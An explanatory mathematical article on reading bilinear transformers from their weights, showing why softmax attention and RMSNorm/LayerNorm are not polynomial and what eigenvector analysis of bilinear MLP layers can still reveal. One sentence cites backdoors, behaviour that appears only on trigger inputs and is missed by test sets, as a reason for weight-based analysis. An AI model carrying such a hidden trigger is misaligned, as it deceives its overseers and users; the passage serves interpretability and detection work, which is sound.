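# Softmax Attention and Normalization in Bilinear Transformers: What Stops a Model from Being Read from Its Weights

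## What does it mean to read a transformer from its weights?

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in nearly all current large language models. Training sets the values of its weights, or parameters, which are a large collection of numbers, and the model processes text by doing a fixed sequence of arithmetic with them. Weight-based analysis studies what a model computes by examining only its parameters, without running it on data. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to break trained networks into parts a person can understand.

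In most transformers, this kind of analysis soon reaches operations it can't handle because they are not sums and products with fixed coefficients. Bilinear transformers remove one such operation. Their MLP layers (the layers that process each position of the text on its own) multiply two linear maps of the input to compute a quadratic polynomial, which is completely described by its coefficients. Bilinear transformers usually keep softmax attention and layer normalization, which are not polynomials.

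### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding matrix $W_E$ turns each token into a vector. Attention layers then alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. An unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector at each position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the logits determine the probabilities for the next token.

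Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads working in parallel. For a position $i$ and each position $j$ up to $i$, a head computes a score from the two residual stream vectors, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

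The matrix $A$ is the attention pattern. The head averages the "value" vectors $W_V x_j$ with weights $A_{ij}$, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result, $\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$, to the residual stream at position $i$. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a head's weights form two separate products. The query-key product $W_Q^\top W_K$, or QK circuit, sets how much each position takes from each earlier one, and the value-output product $W_O W_V$, or OV circuit, sets what it takes.

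A standard MLP layer computes $W_2\, f(W_1 x)$. The entries of $W_1 x$ are the layer's neurons, and the activation function $f$ acts on each one separately. Common choices of $f$ are ReLU, $f(z)=\max(0,z)$, and GELU, $f(z)=z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

Models also rescale the residual stream vector each time a layer takes it as input. LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's $n$ entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* as a cheaper substitute, leaves the mean alone and divides by the root mean square:

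$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_i=\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}\,g_i+b_i, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i=\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac1n\sum_j x_j^2}}\,g_i$$

The gains $g_i$ and biases $b_i$ are learned constants, but the denominator, called the normalization scale, depends on the input. With gains of 1 and no bias, LayerNorm turns $(3,4)$ into $(-1,1)$ and RMSNorm turns it into about $(0.85, 1.13)$. The vector $(6,8)$ gives the same results because the numerator and denominator both double. When the mean is zero, the two formulas agree apart from the bias.

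### Weights and activations

The simplest case of weight-based analysis is a transformer with no layers. It embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so its logits are entries of the matrix $W_U W_E$. Anyone who has the weights can compute this matrix and look up how strongly "Barack" raises the score of "Obama", without running the model on any text. The result holds for every text. The full matrix is still large, with some 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

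Much interpretability research starts from activations, the vectors that appear inside a model while it runs. A researcher feeds the model a lot of text, records the vectors at some layer, and trains a sparse autoencoder on them, which is a small second network that rebuilds each vector from a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Many of these directions seem to stand for something recognizable, such as negation or positive sentiment, and researchers call them features. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2024) argues that such a dictionary describes which features are present but not how the weights form them.

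The choice of text matters too. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on particular trigger inputs. A test set without the trigger will miss the backdoor, even though it must be somewhere in the weights.

### Why an activation function gets in the way

A ReLU neuron with weights 1 and 3 computes $\max(0,\, x_1+3x_2)$. At the input $(2,1)$ its value is 5, and a small increase in $x_2$ raises the value by three times as much. At $(-2,-1)$ its value is 0, and small changes to the input don't affect it. The weights are the same in both cases, so the weights alone don't determine how much $x_2$ contributes.

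Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, described the difficulty in general form. One can write the neurons of a ReLU layer as $m(x)\odot Wx$, where $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication and $m(x)$ is a list of ones and zeros marking which neurons are on. The difficulty lies in $m(x)$, because the only general way to find it is to run the layer on a particular input. Sharkey called this circular, since one must already understand the nonlinear step to explain it.

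GELU has no sharp switch, but it is no easier. Its power series,

$$z\,\Phi(z)=\frac z2+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left(z^2-\frac{z^4}{6}+\dots\right),$$

never ends, so a GELU neuron mixes products of arbitrarily many inputs. Working entry by entry also ties the analysis to individual neurons. One would like to split the input into meaningful directions, pass each through the layer and add up the results, but $\max(0,1)+\max(0,-1)$ is 1 while $\max(0,1-1)$ is 0.

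Elhage and colleagues could still use the weights on either side of a neuron, but they could not use them to follow the computation through its activation function. The path from the tokens to the neuron's input is linear for a fixed attention pattern, and the path from the last MLP's neurons to the logits is linear if one ignores normalization.

### The bilinear layer and its weight tensor

A gated linear unit is an MLP layer that multiplies two linear maps of its input entry by entry, after passing one of them through an activation function. Leaving that function out gives the bilinear layer:

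$$y = D\,(Lx\odot Rx)$$

In Sharkey's terms the modifier $m(x)$ has become $Lx$, a linear function of the input. The layer as a whole is not linear, but its coefficients are easy to find. Hidden unit $h$ has the value $\left(\sum_i L_{hi}x_i\right)\left(\sum_j R_{hj}x_j\right)$. Multiplying this out and applying $D$ gives

$$y_k=\sum_{i,j} B_{kij}\,x_i x_j, \qquad B_{kij}=\sum_h D_{kh}L_{hi}R_{hj}$$

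The three-index array $B$ is the layer's weight tensor. Fixing one output $k$ gives a square matrix $B_k$, called the interaction matrix, whose entry $(i,j)$ is the weight on the product $x_ix_j$ in that output. The output is then $y_k = x^\top B_k\, x$. The interaction matrix for an output direction that combines several entries of $y$ is the same linear combination of their interaction matrices. If the layer has biases, appending a constant 1 to $x$ includes them, because products with that 1 give the linear and constant terms.

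The antisymmetric part of each interaction matrix has no effect. Any square matrix $B_k$ is the sum of a symmetric part $\tfrac12(B_k+B_k^\top)$ and an antisymmetric part $N=\tfrac12(B_k-B_k^\top)$, which satisfies $N^\top=-N$. The number $x^\top N x$ equals its own transpose, $x^\top N^\top x$, which is $-x^\top N x$, so it must be zero. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues add that symmetric tensors and polynomials correspond one to one, so two layers with different $L$ and $R$ but the same symmetrized tensor compute the same function. The individual matrices $L$ and $R$ also depend on arbitrary details of training.

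Symmetry also opens the way to eigenvectors. A real symmetric matrix $Q$ has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_1, v_2,\dots$ of length 1 with real eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$, and in terms of these

$$x^\top Q\,x=\sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2$$

Written in terms of its eigenvectors, $Q$ has no products between different directions, so each eigenvector contributes separately. Keeping the $k$ eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value gives the best $k$-term approximation to $Q$.

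Bilinear layers are worth studying partly because they perform about as well as the MLP layers in common use. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared several MLP layers in a transformer that fills in missing stretches of text, holding parameters and computation equal. The bilinear version reached a held-out log-perplexity (lower is better) of 1.648, against 1.677 for ReLU and 1.679 for GELU. SwiGLU, a gated unit common in current models, did slightly better at 1.636. Each figure comes from one full training run, but in shorter runs repeated four times, the bilinear version led ReLU by 0.037 and the spread between runs was about 0.005. In a 6-layer model trained on short stories, Pearce and colleagues found a loss of 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.321 for SwiGLU after the same number of passes over the data, and practically no difference for the same training time.

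### A worked example

Consider a layer with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad R=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad D=\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

The hidden units are $(x_1+3x_2)(x_1+x_2)$ and $x_2\cdot x_2$, so the output is

$$y=(x_1+3x_2)(x_1+x_2)-2x_2^2=x_1^2+4x_1x_2+x_2^2$$

The interaction matrix and its symmetric part are

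$$B_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\3&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The off-diagonal entries 1 and 3 both multiply $x_1x_2$, and only their sum counts. $Q$ has the eigenvalue 3 with eigenvector $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and the eigenvalue $-1$ with eigenvector $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, which gives

$$y=\tfrac32(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2$$

For the input $(2,1)$ the original weights give $5\cdot3-2\cdot1=13$, and the eigenvector form gives $13.5-0.5=13$. The eigenvector form is easier to understand because the output grows with the square of the sum of the inputs and shrinks with the square of their difference, which is hard to see in $L$, $R$ and $D$. The error from keeping only the larger eigenvalue depends on which inputs occur. It is small at $(2,1)$, where the truncated form gives 13.5, but at $(1,-1)$ the truncated form gives 0 when the true output is $-2$.

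Pearce and colleagues tested the method on a small bilinear image classifier that they trained to follow a known rule. The network had to answer "true" if a picture resembled either a target image of a handwritten 1 or that image's negative, and "false" otherwise. The interaction matrix for the difference between the two outputs had one large positive eigenvalue, with the rest close to zero. Its eigenvector contained the target pattern, and because the formula squares $v\cdot x$, an image that matches either the pattern or its negative gives a large value. The task came from an earlier puzzle, whose solvers had needed the training data and a hint, but they had worked on the puzzle's original network, to which the eigenvector method does not apply.

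### Degree, and what happens when layers stack

The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of input entries multiplied together in any one term, counting repeats, so $x_1^2x_2$ has degree 3. A linear map has degree 1 and a bilinear layer has degree 2.

Suppose a layer of degree $m$ feeds a layer of degree $n$. Each term of the later layer multiplies at most $n$ of its inputs, and each of those inputs is itself a sum of terms with at most $m$ original entries. Multiplying out gives terms with at most $mn$ entries, and the degree of the composition is exactly $mn$ unless the highest terms happen to cancel. Squaring the output of the worked example, for instance, gives

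$$x_1^4+8x_1^3x_2+18x_1^2x_2^2+8x_1x_2^3+x_2^4,$$

which has degree $2\cdot2=4$. Adding a layer's input back to its output, as the residual stream does, leaves a polynomial a polynomial.

A stack of $\ell$ bilinear layers therefore has degree $2^\ell$. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, note that every term in a plain stack has exactly this degree, which hurts generalization because real problems often depend on lower-degree terms. Appending a constant 1 to the input adds those terms. A twelve-layer model has degree 4,096, so its full weight tensor is too large to write out. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues instead keep one small tensor per layer. Together, these tensors determine the full one and allow some exact calculations with it. All of this requires every operation in the model to be a polynomial.

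### From attention-only models to bilinear transformers

The idea arose from a gap in the work of Elhage and colleagues, who analysed transformers of up to two layers with attention but no MLPs, and called the omission "a major weakness of our work". MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard model's parameters. In 2023, Sharkey proposed bilinear layers as a way to include them, and wrote out a one-layer transformer as a sum of paths through attention and MLP weights, with the softmax still inside the attention pattern. In *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and Rigg then used eigenvectors to analyse small trained networks. A classifier of handwritten digits lost less than 1% of its accuracy when they kept only ten eigenvectors per digit. A longer paper by Pearce and colleagues, published at ICLR in 2025, extended the method to language models. The literature is still small,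 and *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a 2026 survey, counts three substantive works on interpretability.

The language models of Pearce and colleagues had 6, 12 and 16 layers and between about 33 million and 335 million parameters. They followed standard designs except for the MLP, so they kept softmax attention and normalization. Each bilinear layer has an exact weight tensor, but normalization first divides the layer's input vector by that vector's own scale, and any information in the vector from other positions came through softmax attention. It is still an open question how far one can follow a computation through the weights of such a model when non-polynomial steps separate its polynomial layers.

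## Why are softmax and normalization not polynomial, and what does that block?

Softmax and normalization are not polynomials because their outputs stay within fixed limits however large the input grows, and the only polynomials with that property are constants. Normalization is much closer to a polynomial, though, because it needs only a division and a square root, while softmax needs exponentials.

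### Attention weights stay between 0 and 1

An attention weight $A_{ij}$ is either constant or not a polynomial in the entries of the residual stream vectors, because softmax keeps it between 0 and 1 and every non-constant polynomial is unbounded. To see why such a polynomial is unbounded, take two points where its values differ. Along the line through them, it is a non-constant polynomial in one variable, so it goes to plus or minus infinity.

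Some attention weights are constant. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is always 1, and a head whose QK circuit is zero gives equal weight to every position it can attend to.

When a head has only two positions to choose from, the weight on one of them depends on the difference $t$ between their scores:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}=\frac12+\frac t4-\frac{t^3}{48}+\dots$$

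The series has infinitely many terms, and $t$ is already a quadratic function of the residual stream vectors. Stopping after the $t^3$ term works well when the scores are close together. At $t=1$ it gives 0.729, close to the true weight of 0.731, but at $t=4$ it gives 0.167, far from the true weight of 0.982.

The proof concerns the whole input space. A model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length has only finitely many possible inputs, and for any function on a finite set of points, some polynomial matches it exactly. But finding that polynomial would mean running the model on every input, which weight-based analysis is meant to avoid. Softmax also can't match a polynomial throughout a small region of input space. It equals a convergent power series around every point, so if it matched a polynomial throughout even a tiny ball, it would match that polynomial everywhere.

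The weight above is not a ratio of polynomials either. If a ratio of two polynomials in $t$ approaches a finite limit as $t$ goes to plus infinity, it approaches the same limit at minus infinity, because the leading terms determine both. The weight approaches 1 at one end and 0 at the other. Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers*, when they studied how many arithmetic steps a transformer needs. They added exponentials and logarithms to the four basic operations because it was unclear how to compute attention without them.

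### Any attention rule that averages

One might hope that the non-polynomial parts of the weights cancel when a head averages its value vectors. Roheda, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold*, showed that they can't cancel in any useful way. They had built an image generator from polynomial layers, which they call Volterra layers, and wanted to know which functions attention could not represent. Their result covers any layer of the form

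$$h_i(X)=x_i+\sum_j \omega_{ij}(X)\,g(x_j),$$

where $X$ is the full set of token vectors, the weights $\omega_{ij}$ are never negative and sum to 1 over $j$ for every input, and $g$ is affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant. If such a layer equals a polynomial on the whole input space, the polynomial is affine. It contains no products of inputs at all.

The proof compares rates of growth. A weighted average can't be longer than the longest vector in it, so the sum grows at most in proportion to the input, plus a constant. Multiplying the input by a large number $\lambda$ multiplies the degree-$J$ part of a polynomial by $\lambda^J$. If $J$ is 2 or more, that part would eventually exceed the bound unless it were zero.

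The attention weights need not be continuous functions of the input, so the result holds for softmax and for every other rule that divides nonnegative scores by their sum. The result also holds with a causal mask, which gives later positions weight zero, and with several heads, since their bounds add up. For a single softmax layer, Roheda and colleagues also proved a stronger version in which the layer only has to match a polynomial on some small region. That proof uses the fact that exponentials of polynomials can cancel each other only if their exponents differ by a constant.

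The argument above requires the values to be affine functions of the layer's input, but most transformers normalize the residual stream before computing values. Normalization makes the conclusion stricter because normalized vectors, and therefore their averages, have bounded length. The only polynomial the layer could then add to the residual stream is a constant.

Roheda and colleagues left open whether a stack of softmax layers can be polynomial, since two non-polynomial layers could in principle combine into a polynomial one. Their growth bound settles the question for stacks made only of attention and residual connections. If every layer's output grows at most in proportion to its input, so does the stack's output, and a polynomial that grows this slowly is affine. The stack can therefore be polynomial only if it is affine. Bilinear MLPs between the attention layers allow faster growth,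 so this argument no longer applies. It would be a strange coincidence if the non-polynomial parts cancelled exactly in a trained model, but the growth bound alone doesn't rule it out.

Attention without normalized weights escapes the result. If a head uses its raw scores as weights, the layer becomes

$$h_i(X)=x_i+\sum_j (x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j)\,W_OW_V x_j,$$

which is a cubic polynomial because each term multiplies one copy of $x_i$ by two copies of $x_j$. Bilinear attention, which replaces the softmax pattern with a product of two score matrices, escapes in the same way and has degree 5. Deleting only the denominator of softmax would not be enough, since the exponentials in the numerator would remain.

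Softmax keeps a head's output within the range of its value vectors. Without it, a sum weighted by raw scores can grow with the size of the vectors and the number of tokens. Roheda and colleagues removed one non-polynomial operation from their own network but used another, RMSNorm, before every polynomial layer to control growth.

### Normalization comes down to one division

Of the four steps in LayerNorm, only the division is a problem. Subtracting the mean is multiplication by a fixed matrix, $C=I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of $n$ ones. The gains form a diagonal matrix $G$. If the next layer starts by multiplying with a weight matrix $W$, the two steps together give

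$$W\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)=\frac{(WGC)\,x}{\sigma(x)}+Wb$$

One can compute $WGC$ and $Wb$ once and store them as the new weights and bias. In a bilinear layer, $W$ stands for both $L$ and $R$. *Flash normalization* (2024) describes merging RMSNorm's gains into the weights this way to make language models faster. The speedup is small, since one model produced 204 tokens per second with RMSNorm and 225 with no normalization at all. The merging is useful for weight-based analysis because it leaves only one input-dependent number per position.

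The centring matrix $C$ can also go into the layers that write to the residual stream. Left-multiplying the embedding, $W_O$, and every MLP output matrix and bias by $C$ keeps the mean of the residual stream at zero. This doesn't change the model's predictions, because every layer reads the stream through a LayerNorm that subtracts the mean anyway. LayerNorm and RMSNorm then differ only in the bias, so we only need to study division by the root mean square, $r(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac1n x^\top x}$.

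An entry of $x/r(x)$ never exceeds $\sqrt n$ in absolute value, so it can't be a polynomial, by the same argument as for softmax. It isn't a ratio of polynomials either. For the input $(t,1)$, the first normalized entry approaches $\sqrt2$ as $t$ goes to plus infinity and $-\sqrt2$ as $t$ goes to minus infinity, but a ratio of polynomials with a finite limit in one direction has the same limit in the other. The square of this entry is $2t^2/(t^2+1)$, so only the square root in $r(x)$ keeps the entry from being a ratio of polynomials.

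### How one input changes the effect of another

Both operations make the effect of one input depend on other, seemingly unrelated inputs. RMSNorm turns $(3,4)$ into about $(0.85, 1.13)$ and $(3,12)$ into about $(0.34, 1.37)$. The first output entry is 60% smaller in the second case, although the first input entry is 3 in both. In softmax, scores of 2 and 0 give the first token a weight of 0.88. Adding a third token with a score of 2 cuts that weight to 0.47.

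A model's weights still determine the relative sizes of the entries. In the normalized vector $(0.34, 1.37)$, the second entry is four times the first, as it was in $(3,12)$. In the softmax example, the first token gets $e^2\approx7.4$ times the attention weight of the second, before and after the third token is added. The entries affect one another only through the denominator they share.

This matters when one tries to trace a computation back to its origins. Suppose the residual stream at some position is the sum of two vectors, $a$ from an attention head and $b$ from an earlier MLP. A bilinear layer without normalization gives

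$$(a+b)^\top B_k\,(a+b)=a^\top B_k a+a^\top (B_k+B_k^\top)\, b+b^\top B_k b,$$

so one can read from the weights how the layer treats $a$ alone, $b$ alone and the two together. With normalization, all three terms carry the factor $1/r(a+b)^2$. The term $a^\top B_k a$ no longer has a fixed contribution, since a large $b$ shrinks it even if the layer has no weights that connect $a$ and $b$. Recording $r$ while the model runs turns the factor into a constant, but the result then holds only for that input.

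### A bilinear MLP after RMSNorm

Write $m(x)=\tfrac1n x^\top x$ for the mean square of a vector, so that $r=\sqrt m$. A bilinear MLP without biases receives $x/r$, with the gains already merged into its weights, and computes

$$y_k=\left(\frac xr\right)^{\!\top} B_k\left(\frac xr\right)=\frac{x^\top B_k\,x}{m(x)}$$

Each of the two linear maps contributes a factor of $1/r$, and the two factors multiply to $1/m$. This removes the square root, so the output is a ratio of two quadratic polynomials.

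*Flash normalization* presents this fact as an engineering trick. The scaling before a bilinear layer can be applied to the layer's output instead, where it becomes division by the mean square. This also works if one of the two linear maps passes through a ReLU, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. It fails for SwiGLU because rescaling the input to its activation function does not rescale the output by the same factor.

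The layer from the earlier worked example, with output $x_1^2+4x_1x_2+x_2^2$, shows the effect. At $(2,1)$ the numerator is 13 and the mean square is 2.5, so the normalized output is 5.2. At $(20,10)$ the numerator is 1,300 and the mean square is 250, which gives 5.2 again. Only the direction of the input counts. In terms of the eigenvectors,

$$y=n\sum_i\lambda_i\cos^2\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the input and the eigenvector $v_i$. For the input $(2,1)$ the squared cosines are 0.9 and 0.1, and $2\,(3\cdot0.9-1\cdot0.1)$ is indeed 5.2. Since the eigenvalues are 3 and $-1$, the output always lies between $-2$ and 6. The eigenvectors that one computes from the weights therefore remain a good description of a single normalized layer.

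Biases bring the square root back. If the layer has biases, or the LayerNorm before it does, the output has the form

$$y_k=\frac{x^\top B_k\,x}{m(x)}+\frac{\ell_k\cdot x}{\sqrt{m(x)}}+c_k,$$

where the vector $\ell_k$ and the number $c_k$ are constants that one can compute from the weights. The linear term has only one factor of $1/r$, with nothing to pair it with. Llama and Mistral, two widely used families of language models, have no biases in their linear layers, so a bilinear model of the same design would avoid this term.

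Implementations also add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the mean square to prevent division by zero. The denominator becomes $m(x)+\epsilon$, which is still a quadratic polynomial, but very short input vectors give smaller outputs than they would without $\epsilon$.

### Attention leaves a square root

Bilinear attention uses two query-key score matrices. For query position $i$ and key position $j$, each score multiplies $x_i/r_i$ by $x_j/r_j$, and the head then multiplies the product of the scores by the value vector, which contains another $x_j/r_j$. The contribution of position $j$ is

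$$\frac{1}{r_i^2\,r_j^3}\,(x_i^\top M_1 x_j)(x_i^\top M_2 x_j)\,W_OW_Vx_j,$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the two QK circuits. The factor $r_i^2$ is just $m(x_i)$, but $r_j^3$ is $m(x_j)\sqrt{m(x_j)}$, so one square root survives.

We can predict this by counting the input vectors in a term. Each one contributes a factor of $1/r$, and an odd number of factors leaves one unpaired. Rotary position embeddings rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions. They don't change the count because the rotation between two given positions is a fixed matrix.

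| Layer after RMSNorm, without biases | Factor outside the polynomial | Square root left? |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear MLP | $1/r_i^2$ | No |
| Attention with one raw score matrix | $1/(r_i\,r_j^2)$ | Yes, from the query position |
| Bilinear attention | $1/(r_i^2\,r_j^3)$ | Yes, from the key position |

Softmax attention doesn't fit in the table because the scales of the query and key vectors are inside the exponential and can't be factored out.

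### What the residual connection does to these ratios

The output of a normalized bilinear MLP doesn't depend on the length of its input, but the residual stream does have a length, and the model adds one to the other. If $N(x)$ is the vector with entries $x^\top B_k x$, the new residual stream vector is

$$x'=x+\frac{N(x)}{m(x)}=\frac{m(x)\,x+N(x)}{m(x)}$$

Suppose the example layer adds its output to the first entry of the stream. Then $(2,1)$ becomes $(7.2, 1)$, while $(20,10)$ becomes $(25.2, 10)$. The MLP adds 5.2 in both cases, which changes the direction of the short vector a lot and that of the long vector only slightly. So the length of the original vector affects the direction of the sum, even though each layer's output doesn't depend on the length of its input.

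The next RMSNorm cancels the denominator $m(x)$, because scaling every entry by the same positive factor doesn't change RMSNorm's output. The next layer therefore receives a normalized version of the polynomial vector $m(x)\,x+N(x)$. For the input $(2,1)$, that vector is $(18, 2.5)$, which has the same direction as $(7.2, 1)$. The second MLP then produces another ratio of polynomials, and so on through the model.

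A residual network that contains only RMSNorm and bias-free bilinear MLPs is therefore a ratio of polynomials at any depth. The numerator of $x'$ has degree 3, and each further layer multiplies the degree by 3 unless something cancels. After twelve layers the numerator has degree 531,441, compared with 4,096 for the same stack without normalization.

This pattern does not hold with attention. Each source position $j$ contributes a term with its own $r_j^3$, so the square roots share no common factor that the next normalization could remove. The mean square of the new vector contains products such as $r_jr_k$ for pairs of positions. The next attention layer then takes a square root of an expression that already contains square roots. The formula gets longer with every layer and every token.

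### Is RMSNorm a tensor network?

A tensor network is a large array built by multiplying smaller arrays and summing over shared indices. Attaching copies of the input to it gives a polynomial in that input. The per-layer tensors that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use to describe a deep bilinear model form such a network. RMSNorm is not a tensor network. If it were, a transformer with bilinear attention, bilinear MLPs and RMSNorm would be polynomial throughout.

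Normalization is not a polynomial, because $x/r(x)$ is bounded and not constant. But the mean square is a quadratic polynomial, so one can keep the numerator and denominator as two separate tensor networks and never divide. This works exactly for the MLP-only models above, but it works for models with attention only if one also keeps the square roots as extra variables.

Roheda and colleagues describe the effect of RMSNorm on a polynomial layer as a "degree-graded reweighting". RMSNorm divides the linear part of the layer by the scale $r$ and the quadratic part by $r^2$. If $r$ were constant, the layer's weights could absorb it, but $r$ changes with the length of the input vector, and so does the balance between the two parts. They prove that a wide enough stack of their layers can represent every polynomial up to a certain degree, but the proof covers only stacks without normalization, and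 they don't claim the result for the network they trained.

Even where the weaker version holds, a ratio allows fewer calculations than a polynomial. One can still check whether two ratios are equal by multiplying each numerator by the other's denominator and comparing coefficients. Measuring how similar two unequal models are is harder. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues do this by averaging the product of the two models' outputs over random inputs from a normal distribution. For polynomials the average is a finite sum, because every product of inputs has a known average, such as 1 for $x^2$ and 3 for $x^4$. No general formula of this kind exists once a model divides by the length of a vector that its earlier layers produced. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that non-polynomial steps between components prevent such calculations, especially for mechanisms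 that span several layers.

### Normalizing queries and keys

Some transformers apply a further normalization to the query and key vectors inside each head, which keeps the attention scores from becoming too large. OpenELM, an open family of language models, is one example. In such a model the score between two positions is

$$\frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top G_Q G_K W_K\,x_j}{\rho_Q(x_i)\,\rho_K(x_j)},$$

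where $\rho_Q(x_i)$ is the root mean square of the query vector $W_Qx_i$, $\rho_K(x_j)$ is that of the key vector, and the diagonal matrices $G_Q$ and $G_K$ contain the gains. The scale of the earlier RMSNorm no longer appears. As *Flash normalization* points out, the second normalization cancels it, apart from the small effect of $\epsilon$.

One scale has replaced another, but the new ones are worse for weight-based analysis. The old scale $r_i$ was the same for every head in the layer, and in bilinear attention it appeared twice for the query position, so the square root vanished. The new scales depend on the query and key weights. Bilinear attention has two sets of queries and two sets of keys, and the factor in front of each term becomes

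$$\frac{1}{\rho_{Q_1}(x_i)\,\rho_{Q_2}(x_i)\,\rho_{K_1}(x_j)\,\rho_{K_2}(x_j)\,r_j}$$

These are square roots of five different quadratic polynomials, and in general no two of them combine. Four are specific to each head, and the whole layer shares the fifth. Treating the scales as known numbers therefore requires tracking four per head at each position, plus the shared one.

The gains are also harder to fold, because putting them into $W_Q$ or $W_K$ would change $\rho_Q$ and $\rho_K$. They have to stay between the two matrices, as in the formula above. With rotary embeddings, the rotation sits there too, and *Flash normalization* merges the gains with it.

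### The final normalization and the output softmax

Two more non-polynomial steps come after the last layer. The model normalizes the final residual stream vector before it computes the logits, and a softmax over the vocabulary turns the logits into probabilities. These steps interfere much less with reading the model from its weights because no later layer uses their results.

The final RMSNorm divides all the logits at a position by the same positive number, so it can change the gaps between them but not their order. The output softmax also preserves their order, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. Suppose two tokens would have logits of 10 and 6 without the final normalization. If RMSNorm divides them by 2, the logits become 5 and 3, and the first token is $e^2\approx7.4$ times as likely as the second. If it divides them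 by 4, the first token is only $e\approx2.7$ times as likely.

A model whose layers are all polynomial can therefore keep its final normalization and softmax, and we can still read from its weights which of two tokens gets the higher probability. The exception is a final LayerNorm with a bias. The bias adds a fixed amount to each logit after the division, which can reverse the order of two tokens with close logits when the divisor is large. Confidence and cross-entropy loss always depend on both the normalization and the softmax.

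## What can be read while softmax and normalization stay in the model?

In a bilinear transformer with softmax and normalization, the weights alone give each MLP layer's exact output for any normalized input. Reading more than this requires information from a run of the model. One can follow a computation through attention by freezing the attention pattern, which means treating the pattern observed on one input as a constant. Freezing the normalization scales as well makes it possible to follow the computation through the whole model. The results are then exact only for that input.

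### One MLP layer

An interaction matrix shows how an MLP layer computes one output direction, so someone has to choose that direction first. The choice is easy in an image classifier because each class has its own output direction. But a middle layer of a language model writes vectors that later layers use, and its weights come with no list of meaningful directions.

Pearce and colleagues took the directions from sparse autoencoders, which they trained on the inputs and outputs of the MLP layers. Each autoencoder rebuilt a vector from 30 features at a time. Suppose the layer's input is a sum of features, $x=\sum_b z_b f_b$, where $f_b$ is the direction of feature $b$ and $z_b$ its strength. If the output autoencoder detects feature $a$ by projecting onto the direction $d_a$, then the strength of that feature, before the autoencoder discards weak ones, is

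$$\sum_{b,c}\tilde B_{abc}\,z_b z_c,\qquad \tilde B_{abc}=\sum_{k,i,j} d_{ak}\,B_{kij}\,f_{bi}\,f_{cj}$$

The coefficient $\tilde B_{abc}$ measures how strongly a pair of input features drives an output feature. Once the two dictionaries exist, one can compute it from the weights.

Their main example, which they say they cherry-picked, comes from the fourth layer of a 6-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. One output feature is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" and "nice" more likely. Its largest coefficients pair a negation feature with a feature that promotes negative words. Neither kind of feature has much effect by itself, so the output feature needs both, like an AND gate. When the current word is a negation, the layer turns a tendency towards "bad" into one towards "good".

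The interaction matrix for this feature has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. A product of two quantities gives exactly this kind of pair, because $sn=\tfrac14(s+n)^2-\tfrac14(s-n)^2$. Let $s$ be the strength of the sentiment and $n$ that of the negation. If the eigenvectors pointed exactly along the sum and the difference of the two directions, the two terms would add up to

$$0.31\,(s+n)^2-0.33\,(s-n)^2=1.28\,sn-0.02\,s^2-0.02\,n^2,$$

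which is almost a pure product. The trained layer is less tidy. The two-eigenvector approximation has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true strength, which corresponds to less than half of the variance. On inputs where the feature is active, the correlation is higher, at 0.76.

Pearce and colleagues then checked many features in three models, about two thirds of the way through the layers of each. One was the story model, and the other two, with 12 and 16 layers, they had trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Predictions from a single eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's strength, and with two eigenvectors the correlation was above 0.75 for most features. Because these figures cover only inputs on which the feature is active, they don't measure how well the eigenvectors predict whether it is active.

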